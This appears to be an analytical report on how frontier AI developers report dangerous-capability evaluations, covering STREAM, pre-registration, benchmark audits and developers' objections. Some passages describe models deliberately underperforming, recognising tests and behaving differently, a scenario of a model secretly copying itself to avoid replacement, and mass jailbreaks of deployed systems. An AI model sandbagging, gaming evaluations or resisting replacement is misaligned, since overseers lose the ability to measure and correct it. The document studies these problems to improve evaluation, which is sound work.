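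Three weeks later, Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the same rating. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests, and it hadn't improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a relative capability assessment. It is a sensible way to test a model that is close to its predecessor, but the uncertainty in the first rating carries over to the second. By naming the disqualifying weaknesses, Anthropic partly serves the purpose of STREAM's falsification conditions, because readers learn what kind of improvement would count against the rating.

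Anthropic was more specific about AI research, saying its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development. Outsiders can hold a company to a figure like that more easily than to a phrase such as "rare expert talent", but they still depend on the company's own measurements.

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark shows why STREAM asks about training data. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of the benchmark's 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, and Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards disabled. With that many items, the lead is far too large to be sampling error. Anthropic's 10.2% relative improvement understates the change in one respect, since the share of vulnerabilities missed fell from 18.7% to 10.4%. But the vulnerabilities were already public, so Mythos 5.2 may have read about some of them in training. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*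 (2026) gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. A reader would want to know how many of the vulnerabilities became public before then.

#### OpenAI

OpenAI sorts the biological tests in its GPT-6.2 card into three groups: those used to assess its High risk level, those used to assess the more serious Critical level, and "additional informational assessments". This is close to the minimum STREAM asks for on thresholds, because readers can see which tests could have changed the company's decision.

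A finished card doesn't show when OpenAI assigned each test to its group. A developer could move a test with an unfavorable score into the informational group after seeing the result. Readers could check for this if the developer had registered the groups beforehand.

Some of the tests are labelled "exploratory". Turner reports that one is Bio-Probe, in which the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment will support the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers should not have been in the training data. The label is appropriate because the test is small. If each result counted as one right or wrong answer, a model that got 15 of the 21 right would score 71%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 86%, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

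OpenAI also keeps a dated log of changes to its card for GPT-6 Astra, which it published on 3 September 2026 (OpenAI 2026). The entry for 22 September records that OpenAI updated some of the alignment evaluations and added the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. CONSORT includes a similar reporting item for changes made after a trial begins. However, OpenAI's log covers only changes to the published card, while PREP-Eval's final report would also cover changes made during testing, when a developer has the most freedom to choose a convenient result.

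Only some of the GPT-6.2 tests still support a safety claim, because of how OpenAI has already rated the models. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI treats both models as High for biological and chemical capabilities and Critical for cybersecurity. He noted that scores on the High-level biological tests had fallen slightly, and worried that the models might be underperforming on purpose. Since OpenAI already treats the models as High, a falsely low score on those tests wouldn't remove any safeguards. Weak elicitation would do more harm on the Critical-level biological tests, because OpenAI still relies on those results to justify not rating the models Critical.

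#### An outside test of GPT-6.2

Testing by SecureBio, an outside group, showed how much results depend on the version tested. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers several variants of the same underlying model. One had its biological classifiers (separate filters around the model) switched off, another had no biological safeguards, and others had the full safeguards customers would get.

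In SecureBio's screening-evasion test, an early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have hidden that those refusals depended almost entirely on the classifiers.

SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, 15 weekdays later if both dates count. It received the updated release candidates on 6 November, so it had about a week to test them. In total, it had more time than the week or less given to outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, but less than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, two working days after receiving the final report. Competition may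 leave little time for longer evaluations, since TecAdmin counts new flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI within ten days that month.

#### Google and Meta

Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon has separate sections on elicitation, independent external testing, and whether the model recognised tests or deliberately underperformed in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domain. None of the three 2025 reports fully met STREAM's standard for elicitation. According to Mowshowitz, Google could not rule out in the model card's summary that the model had reached several of its risk thresholds. Imperfect elicitation matters less when a developer admits this than when it claims that a danger is absent, provided that it adds the safeguards the thresholds require.

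Meta has changed the most since Llama 4. It has promised to report how it tested its models, where the evaluations fell short, and how it closed the gaps. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes how Meta decided to release the model and covers chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control.

Meta's later reports raise a problem that STREAM's scoring doesn't address. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers only the assessments that Meta considered most relevant to that version. In the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, some new tests may have no comparison with version 1.0. Both choices are reasonable for an update, and Meta discloses them. But STREAM scores only the tests that appear in a report, so a developer could drop a test on which the new model did badly and lose no points. Readers can guard against this by comparing the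 lists of tests in successive reports. A registered plan would make this check easier, because the developer would have named the tests before knowing the scores.

### Settings missing from public benchmark results

Developers also publish many ordinary benchmark scores, and the evidence on these is broader. *Evaluation Cards* combines public records on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. It checks whether each result comes with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template, the limit on answer length and the degree of randomness.

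At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where both developers and third parties had reported, developers completed 0.0% of the fields and third parties completed 16.6%. Documentation of the benchmarks themselves had a median of only 10.7% of fields completed.

These figures may overstate how much developers withhold. The database draws on collections of results and automatically generated descriptions of benchmarks, so it could miss a setting that a developer reported in an appendix. The 10.7% figure measures completeness against a new list of fields that the benchmarks' creators had never seen. The comparison between developers and third parties is more informative because it applies the same list to both, though the two groups may have published in different kinds of places.

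Few results have been independently confirmed. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of those gaps probably come from different prompts or settings rather than mistakes, but readers can't check this when the settings aren't reported.

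*Evaluation Cards* takes a different route to adoption from STREAM. It argues that forms evaluators must fill in by hand have historically had little uptake, so its system extracts most of the information from public sources. Automated extraction can capture only public information, and the paper leaves pilot runs, commitments made before testing and changes made during it to linked pre-registration systems. An automated card could therefore show that a developer had omitted its prompt template, but not that it had tried twenty prompts and reported one.

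### How outsiders rate the developers

Ratings of whole companies are less precise than a count of missing settings, but they cover more developers. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven experts assigned grades in six domains. The domain closest to evaluation standards, risk assessment, covers tests for dangerous capabilities, elicitation, uplift trials, independent review of safety evaluations, external testing before release, and rewards for people who report system vulnerabilities.

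| Company | Overall | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

OpenAI led on risk assessment because of its broader set of evaluations and its varied work with external testers. The panel credited Anthropic with strong elicitation in its tests of autonomous research and scheming, but advised it to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones. The panel also wanted OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable.

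Support for a standard does not reliably predict a company's grade in the Index. Mistral signed the EU's Code of Practice and got an F for risk assessment, while Meta refused to sign and got a D+. The comparison is not entirely fair, because signatories send their fullest reports to the EU AI Office, and the public may never see them. The Commission's enforcement powers also took effect only in August, two months after the Index stopped collecting evidence.

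Readers also can't learn from a letter grade whether a particular report stated its number of runs. The Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, and the reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute campaigns for stronger AI safety rules, so a developer might dispute its choice of standards, but it publishes the evidence behind the grades.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Most of the team came from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. The frameworks describe what companies promise to do, so the scores do not measure their practice. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice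 on every criterion would score 54%. That is close to the 52% that a composite of the best 2025 reports would earn under STREAM, though the two scales measure different things.

The scores for independent checks were especially low. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero. If a company has no internal auditor with a mandate to check, even its managers may not know whether staff changed an evaluation after seeing the results. An outside evaluator can check this only if its agreement lets it see the original plan.

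Many commitments also left companies free to decide later, using phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in promises about important steps, including pausing development. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. A company can publish a detailed report without stating a limit that its results could exceed.

Stelling and colleagues caution that they measured whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that a company may do more or less than its framework promises. They also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. In 2026, the Future of Life Institute similarly found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached their red lines.

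A framework that combined the best commitments from all 12 companies would score 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis and evaluation, its lowest-scoring area and the one that testing protocols are meant to improve. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that methods of analysing risk from frontier AI may still need to be developed.

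## What do developers object to, and what are the replies?

When developers ask governments not to write their methods into rules, they often argue that the methods are immature. Most of their recorded objections come through the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes what its member companies can agree on and so may hide differences between them. No frontier developer appears to have published a comment on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guide to benchmarks. The public comments from Princeton University and NFHA both asked NIST for more. The Forum commented on two other NIST documents, a 2024 draft about the misuse of powerful models and a 2025 outline of a standard for AI testing. Anthropic and Meta have also objected individually.

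### Methods change faster than standards

A program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays takes one kind of input and gives one kind of answer, so its makers can list beforehand what to test. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) contrasts such programs with general-purpose models, whose capabilities and risks are "far more challenging to specify ex ante" (in advance). A fixed list of tests could miss new capabilities in the next model.

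The Forum asked NIST for separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models and wanted that guidance to feed into the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It did not argue against standards as such. Two business groups that are not developers put more weight on flexibility. SIIA, a software trade association, asked for the 2024 misuse draft to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce commented in 2025 that voluntary standards can accommodate rapid technological change.

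Supporters of standards reply that people can revise them. Weidinger and colleagues want evaluators to keep refining their measures, as car safety regulators did, and McCaslin and colleagues called STREAM "version 1" because they planned to update it. This reply depends on somebody making the revisions, and STREAM still appears to be at version 1.

How quickly a rule goes out of date also depends on what it specifies. METR's one-hour threshold was out of date for the strongest models within two years. But even when today's benchmarks are obsolete, developers will still be able to report how many questions they asked and whether the safeguards were on. The objection is therefore sound against a standard that names benchmarks or scores, but weak against one that lists what to disclose.

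For individual results, the Frontier Model Forum suggests in its report on capability assessments that developers leave a margin for better elicitation, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time. A developer could write that margin into a registered plan. Using the 1.3-fold improvement from McCaslin and colleagues' sample forecast as the margin would lower Apex 2.7's rule-out threshold from 60% to 46%.

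### Flaws that appear during testing

In the same report, the Forum says that some developers pre-register assessments by writing down their research questions, scoring criteria and statistical plans in advance. It accepts that this guards against "fishing" for results. Its main objection is that the science is young and evaluators often discover the limits of a design only once they are running it, so pre-registration "may sometimes be undesirable".

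Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) contains a good example, though it involves a test of social bias, not dangerous capabilities. The test, BBQ, scores a model from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0, which staff took as progress. Then one of BBQ's main developers, who worked at Anthropic, asked whether they had checked that the models were answering the questions, and it turned out that the models were not.

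The main proposals all allow changes to the plan, so they would not have left Anthropic reporting a meaningless zero. PREP-Eval accepts any departure that the evaluators explain, and McCaslin and colleagues let developers change a registered interpretation if they acknowledge the change. Anthropic could have published the planned score, the extra check and its result. It might also have caught the problem sooner, since a colleague who reviewed the plan could have asked the same question before any model ran.

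Logging deviations therefore answers the objection as the Forum states it, but a developer that logs forty changes may look careless beside one that registered nothing. The Forum also accepts some advance commitments, saying that many developers may decide beforehand how large a jump in performance will trigger a fuller assessment. A developer that can do this could also register the score that would decide the outcome of that assessment.

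Developers have a related worry about elicitation. The Forum points out that a model may fail a test with today's tools and pass it with tools released later, so a protocol that required a fixed set of tools would understate the danger. In 2023, Anthropic made a similar complaint about HELM, Stanford's suite of benchmarks, which prompted every company's model in the same way. Anthropic had trained Claude on a particular dialogue format, and without it Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic answers.

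Supporters reply that a protocol can fix the effort and the decision rule but leave the prompts open, with tuning done on separate questions. This addresses protocols that developers write for themselves, but an outside tester also needs the developer's knowledge of its model. Anthropic reported that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that audited its models for dangerous capabilities, had kept details of its approach private to protect the audit. After reading the final report, Anthropic's staff realised they could have helped the auditors find more. An auditor could avoid this problem by sharing its elicitation methods early and withholding only the final tasks.

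### Too little time before release

Other people have mostly made this objection on developers' behalf. McCaslin and colleagues describe companies producing model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and cite press accounts of safety teams under intense time pressure. The Forum gives a milder account of timing. It says that automated comparisons with an older model take days. A bottleneck assessment of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the testers receive the model, and longer if they find something that needs investigation. The Forum wants testing windows to leave time for such investigations.

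A developer can do much of the paperwork before the model exists. Seventeen of STREAM's 28 criteria cover the threat, the test and the comparisons, and most of these describe things settled before testing starts. McCaslin and colleagues supply a three-page template, and suggest that developers reuse the threat descriptions from their safety frameworks and have outside evaluators fill in the parts about tests they built. The UK AI Security Institute already drafts its reports early to save time.

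This doesn't help with the criteria that need results, especially those on what the results mean. The Forum suggests that a developer can add safeguards strong enough for any plausible outcome, release the model to a limited group and continue testing in parallel. This is reasonable for misuse by people with few resources, since the developer can tighten access if the tests go badly. But the Forum says that reversible releases mainly help with risks that grow gradually, and much less with sudden, severe harm. The approach also can't work for a model whose weights are public.

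### Cost

Anthropic's 2023 account describes some of the engineering involved. One of its best engineers needed an uninterrupted week to implement BBQ, which had taken its creators about two person-years to build. Anthropic tried BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tests by more than 450 contributors, found bugs in some of them, and gave up on it. The outside audit by the Alignment Research Center took staff time away from internal evaluations. Free software such as the UK institute's Inspect has probably made some of this easier since.

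These are the costs of testing, and STREAM mainly adds the cost of describing tests that a developer has already run. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. A few pages of description cost little compared with the testing itself. The specimen protocol for Apex 2.7, for example, needs 1,440 expert markings. At the sample report's eight minutes each, that is 192 hours of work, or about $38,000 if graders earn the $200 an hour paid to human test-takers in the sample report. Putting 15 experts through the eight-hour test costs another $24,000 before bonuses.

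A developer that finds human scores too expensive can also earn full credit for its explanation by giving a rough estimate of the cost. The cost objection is therefore weak against STREAM. It has more force against proposals that require extra testing, such as running every task five times, as the Princeton researchers want.

This objection is strongest against human uplift studies. The Forum calls them extremely resource-intensive and says that running one for every model may be neither feasible nor informative. It prefers occasional studies of the overall risk from AI, whose results developers can apply to representative models. Hong and colleagues' trial supports this view. They supervised 153 people for eight weeks and still could not tell whether the AI helped with the core tasks, so a developer could hardly run a conclusive trial for each of several models a year.

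The weak point is applying the trial's result to a newer model. A null result from mid-2025 models is weak evidence about models released a year later, unless something connects the two, such as a benchmark whose scores track success in the laboratory. Nine successes are too few to test that connection. A developer that relies on an old trial should at least declare the connection as an assumption, as Barnett and Thiergart propose, and say what would make it fail.

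### Trade secrets and dangerous details

In its *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800-1* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum agreed that openness about safety tests is crucial for checking them, but warned that publishing too much could help attackers get past a model's protections. The Forum later addressed this problem for biology with reporting tiers that sort information by who should see it. It was concerned about information hazards (details that would help an attacker) and attention hazards (publicity that makes attackers notice a possibility). Some items can move between tiers depending on what the evaluation finds.

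| Tier | Who sees it | Usually here, whatever the result | Depends on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public | Anyone | The research question, field of biology, general method, type of participants and limitations; methods and results for public benchmarks | Models tested, example tasks, method of analysis, main findings |
| 2. Trusted networks | Governments, trusted researchers, other developers, important vendors | Detailed methods, including proprietary benchmarks | Full threat models, detailed interpretation, outline of elicitation techniques |
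| 3. Private | The developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Training data and private datasets | Specific weaknesses in a model |

The tiers are less restrictive than they appear. The Frontier Model Forum says every report on a benchmark should include one example question, with dangerous details removed. Yet the 2025 reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, all represented by the Forum, did not fully meet STREAM's version of this requirement, so fear of helping attackers does not explain the shortfall.

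The main dispute is over disclosing elicitation techniques. The Forum puts even an outline of them in the second tier, but notes in a footnote that many experts wanted this information public and that there was not enough agreement to put it in the first. It suggests publishing the number of hours staff spent on elicitation and general principles, such as whether the model used tools. Publishing the hours would fill a gap in STREAM.

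STREAM lets developers have a third party attest to the remaining details instead of publishing them. They can do this for any item they reasonably believe would be harmful to publish, including items the standard doesn't flag. This largely answers both the security and commercial objections, provided the third party says what it checked. A developer may still not want to share its best prompting methods with a government or an auditor, but it already has to trust outside evaluators with an unreleased model.

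The Forum's idea of letting disclosure depend on the result deserves more attention. The Forum reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability. Such a claim needs outside scrutiny, and the details of a failed attempt are less useful to an attacker. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer might publish little beyond the overall risk level. For Apex 2.7, the developer could publish every prompt behind the 47.3% score but withhold the scaffolding behind the 63.7%.

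This suits rule-out tests, where readers most need to know how hard the staff tried. But the developer decides which case applies after seeing the scores, so a company with one low and one high score could publish the low result in full, call the high one hazardous and say almost nothing about it. To prevent this, the developer could register beforehand that it will publish every average score and that only the methods behind a high score may stay private.

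### Leaked questions

Anthropic compared a model that has seen test questions in training to a student who has seen the exam beforehand. In a 2024 comment, the Forum warned that published test data could end up in future training data and spoil the test. It suggested publishing some of the prompts and hiding the rest, so that outsiders can check what kind of questions are used without seeing the whole test.

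The risk from publishing questions depends on how many are published. Memorising one of Apex 2.7's 48 questions would raise a model's score by at most about two percentage points. If half of them leaked, a model that memorised those and answered 47.3% of the rest correctly would score about 74%. A developer can therefore publish a single example, as STREAM requires, with little risk, and can drop that question from the next test. The Forum's version needs more care, because "a subset" could mean two questions or twenty.

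Leaks can also work against the developer. In a rule-out test, the likely harm from a leak is a false alarm. In a relative capability assessment, though, a leak can produce a false all-clear. If the older, approved model had memorised some of the questions and the new one had not, the new one could score lower despite being more capable. Developers that rely on these comparisons have the strongest reason to keep their questions secret, and should report whether they checked both models' training data.

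### Competitors that publish less

Developers might object that a developer that published both of Apex 2.7's scores would look more dangerous than a rival that published only a low one. This objection is an inference from developers' commercial position, and the Forum does not raise it in either of its comments to NIST.

A shared standard would remove the competitive disadvantage if every developer followed it, but a voluntary one can't ensure that. Laws set a minimum, though a one-paragraph summary might meet California's. Outside ratings can also reward openness. The three developers whose 2025 biology reports were among the most detailed also received the three highest overall grades in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, although the index covers much more than reporting.

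In 2023, Anthropic proposed a public "AI safety leaderboard", modelled on NIST's tests of face recognition software. Those tests had exposed higher error rates for women and people of colour, which put pressure on vendors to improve. A leaderboard would work less well for dangerous capabilities because a low score makes a company look safer, so whoever ran it would need to do the elicitation independently.

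Competition also affects what developers compare their models with. The Forum has twice asked NIST to endorse measuring marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with search engines, other AI models and other tools. This is sensible when the comparison is a search engine, as in uplift studies. It works badly when the comparison is a rival's latest model, because small increases can then add up to a large one unnoticed, as McCaslin and colleagues warn. The company with the weakest safeguards would also lower the standard for the rest, because a danger it had already released would no longer count as marginal.

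### Legal exposure

Meta's refusal to sign the EU Code of Practice in July 2025 is the clearest legal objection from a single company. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, complained of legal uncertainty and overreach, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He also argued that the code would hold back AI in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Meta had already complained that the Commission's work on general-purpose AI stifled innovation (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

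The complaint about overreach has some basis, because the Code adds specific duties, such as using independent external evaluators, to the general terms of Article 55. The complaint about uncertainty is less convincing, because Meta still has to comply with Article 55 and has less guidance on how to do so without the Code. OpenAI, by contrast, called the Code a workable way to meet the EU's rules. Mistral and other European companies asked for a two-year delay to the Act. The Commission declined, and Mistral signed the Code anyway.

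Public commitments carry a different legal risk, though this is again an inference from a developer's position, and the Forum and Meta do not raise it in these statements. A regulator or litigant can cite a threshold that a company has published. California's SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a registered plan could become evidence that a company had left out a result.

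Proponents can reduce this risk but not remove it, since a commitment that nobody could enforce would be worth little. Dated logs help an honest developer by showing when and why it changed its mind. The risk also depends on the wording of the decision rule, because a promise to pause development exposes a company far more than a promise to run further tests. Several developers have already weakened their pledges to pause. The specimen protocol for Apex 2.7 calls only for a promise to run further tests.

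Anthropic raised a legal problem that no reporting standard can solve. A model under test might output legally controlled information, such as material on nuclear weapons, which could put the testers in legal trouble. Testers with security clearances may also be unable to tell the developer what they found. Anthropic asked governments for a legal safe harbour for such tests and a procedure for sharing sensitive findings. McCaslin and colleagues can only ask developers to explain how these restrictions affect their evidence. In one of their sample passages, the developer has no human scores because export controls would have required 6 to 12 months of approvals for each technical area. In another, the developer uses thresholds set by a panel of biosecurity experts instead.

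## Would full compliance make an evaluation trustworthy?

Developers mostly object that the standards ask too much, but other critics worry that a developer could meet them all and still publish a misleading result. McCaslin and colleagues call public transparency about tests for dangerous capabilities crucial for building trust in AI development. Brundage and colleagues think that transparency alone can't produce well-calibrated trust in the most capable systems, because many relevant details are legitimately confidential and only experts can interpret them. These positions are compatible, since transparency may be necessary but not sufficient, and Rishi Bommasani and Chris Painter co-wrote both papers.

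Even if the developer of Apex 2.7 registered its plan, followed it and earned full marks under STREAM, the 47.3% it reported could still mislead readers. The questions are the first place to look for a fault.

### Wrong answer keys

A test has construct validity if it measures what its users take it to measure. For example, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) note in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that people who score as extraverted on a personality questionnaire should also behave that way in daily life. Audits in 2026 found a more basic fault in some of the most widely used AI benchmarks, which marked many correct answers as wrong.

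SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. The model reads a description of each problem, changes the code, and gets credit only if the new code passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 from an older, faultier one by having three expert engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping the 500 that seemed sound.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wondered whether the remaining failures reflected the models' limitations. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers examined each of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults. In one, the hidden tests required a function name that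 the description never mentioned, so a good solution that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 hardest problems, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems (16%). If the rest were sound, a model that solved every fair problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%, leaving the leading models almost no room to improve. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 problems, and checking only problems that models failed can't reveal faults that make a problem too easy.

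The audit also found leaks. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes. The leaks raised scores while the faulty tests lowered them, and a reader who saw only the total score could not separate the two effects.

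OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks among the 731 public ones, and a separate group of engineers found 249. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587. By the lower count of broken tasks, 531 were sound, so at least 56 of those passes were on broken tasks. Some tasks had tests so loose that an incomplete fix would pass.

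FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs it with funding from OpenAI, had expert mathematicians review every problem. Second reviews of a random sample suggested that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, or 42% of the original 350, which is about eight times the 1 in 20 first estimated.

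*FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, backlist's repost of Epoch's announcement, reports that scores rose on the corrected version while the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. If that pattern is common, benchmark errors matter less to a developer that only compares a new model with an old one than to a developer that compares a score with a fixed threshold.

### Would a protocol or a report have exposed the faults?

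OpenAI and Epoch AI found these errors by re-examining individual problems. OpenAI started with those that a strong model kept failing, and both organisations later used AI systems to help search. OpenAI says such faults have recently become easier to detect because newer models can check problems, tests and transcripts in more depth. An unchanged benchmark that passed expert review in 2024 may therefore fail a better review two years later.

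A complete report of results on SWE-bench Verified in 2025 would not have revealed much. A developer could have described where the problems came from, how they were scored and how three experts had checked each one, and the report would have done very well on test quality under criteria like STREAM's. The criterion on training data might have prompted someone to check whether the problems had leaked, but a developer can meet it by disclosing that it did not check.

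Some of the protocols would have helped more. METR's 2024 protocol requires reading the records of failed attempts, and anyone who did so would have seen the same error message repeatedly on the problem with the unmentioned function name. NIST's draft guide suggests publishing results for each question, which would let outsiders notice the problems that every model fails. For a biological weapons test, a third party would have to do this checking.

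When a test is meant to rule out a danger, an answer key that rejects correct answers is the more dangerous kind of fault. Suppose that Apex 2.7's graders follow a key that rejects correct answers to 16% of the questions. A model that deserved 65% would score about 55%, below the 60% threshold. If the undergraduates whose score set the threshold took the same faulty test, their score would also be too low, and the comparison might still hold. But it would not hold if the model was better than the students at finding valid methods that the question-writers had not thought of, because the model would then lose more points than the students.

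A protocol could deal with this by requiring a fresh check of the answer key each time a developer uses the test for a release decision. The check should cover every question the model failed and a random sample of those it passed. With 48 questions, this would take the experts who are already grading a few days.

### Answers about behaviour

A test with a perfect answer key can still measure the wrong thing. Many safety tests describe a situation and ask the model what it would do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that the answers are unlikely to represent how the same model behaves as an agent using software tools on real tasks.

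In their example, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will replace it tomorrow and asks whether it will secretly copy itself. A real agent would receive a long stream of chat messages, emails and files, with the replacement mentioned in one email between a lunch plan and a fire safety policy. It would have to notice the email, work out what it meant and then act through its tools. Its inputs, possible actions, interaction with its surroundings and internal processing would all differ from those in the questionnaire. A model that answers "no" is also predicting its own behavior, and may be wrong.

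They call their arguments and evidence preliminary and say the question is still open. They also leave out tests of capability, so their criticism doesn't apply directly to Apex 2.7's questions. It does apply to claims that a model is aligned or trustworthy when the evidence is a questionnaire. Even if a developer fully reported the number of scenarios, the scoring and the confidence intervals, readers would still not know how the model acts when it has access to a company's files.

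### Models that recognise a test

Researchers running drug trials try to keep patients from knowing which treatment they are getting, but evaluators have no dependable way to keep a model from working out that it is being tested. Some frontier models recognise tests and behave differently as a result. When Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model said it was being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty with Mythos 5.2.

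A statistical claim can weaken greatly if the model recognises that it is being tested. Normally, 300 runs without an incident put the true incident rate below about 1%. If the model recognised 240 of those runs as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 60 runs are evidence of its ordinary behaviour, and the limit rises to about 5%. If it recognised all 300, the evaluators have learned nothing about how it behaves when it thinks nobody is testing it.

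A model may suspect it is being tested without writing that down, so staff can't simply remove the affected runs. A reporting standard could require developers to publish the share of runs in which the model mentioned being tested, but the share in which it suspected a test could be higher.

In a capability test, the corresponding worry is that a model will do badly on purpose. Password-locked models, which evaluators train to hide an ability, are only a partial check on this, because a method that uncovers their hidden ability may not work on a model that learned to hide one in some other way.

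The better remedies are in the test's design. Evaluators can remove cues that reveal it is a test and watch for suspicious behaviour while it runs. Realistic inputs of the kind Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe would probably help with both problems, since a cluttered workspace is closer to real use and looks less like a test. This is expensive and may have to be repeated for each generation of models.

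### Compliance in form only

Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could "devolve into a checkbox exercise", and reporting standards face the same risk. STREAM's specific questions reduce this risk for facts such as the number of runs. They work less well where a developer has to give a reason, since a reviewer using STREAM mainly checks that the reason is there. For example, a developer could state that its model would move to a higher risk tier if it raised novices' success rate to 95%, and register that condition with a third party. It would receive full credit even though no model is likely to meet the condition.

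The developer also chooses which tests to run, and registration doesn't ensure that it chooses well. A developer that has watched three earlier versions of a model fail a benchmark can register that benchmark for the fourth version, fairly confident of the result, and everything in its report would still be true.

For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define the metrics and criteria, instead of only validating an approach the company has selected. This takes more trust and more money than a checklist. It also partly addresses developers' complaint that fixed lists of tests go out of date, because an auditor can pick new tests for each model.

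A badly designed disclosure rule can reduce testing. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the assessment has no minimum requirements, the company has a reason to skip it or do it less rigorously. They are writing about laws, but the same reasoning applies to STREAM, where each additional test adds about 20 criteria. A developer with a mediocre report could raise its average by dropping the tests it documented worst. A reporting standard would be safer alongside a minimum set of risks that every developer has to test for.

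### Can a low score support a claim of safety?

In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They concluded that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, mainly because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the model could do. In one large competition in 2025, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 AI systems already in public use.

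This seems to contradict McCaslin and colleagues' sample report, in which a score below 60% is strong evidence that Apex 2.7 lacks the capability of concern. But strong evidence does not rule the capability out, and how far it falls short depends heavily on whether the tests could all fail for the same reason.

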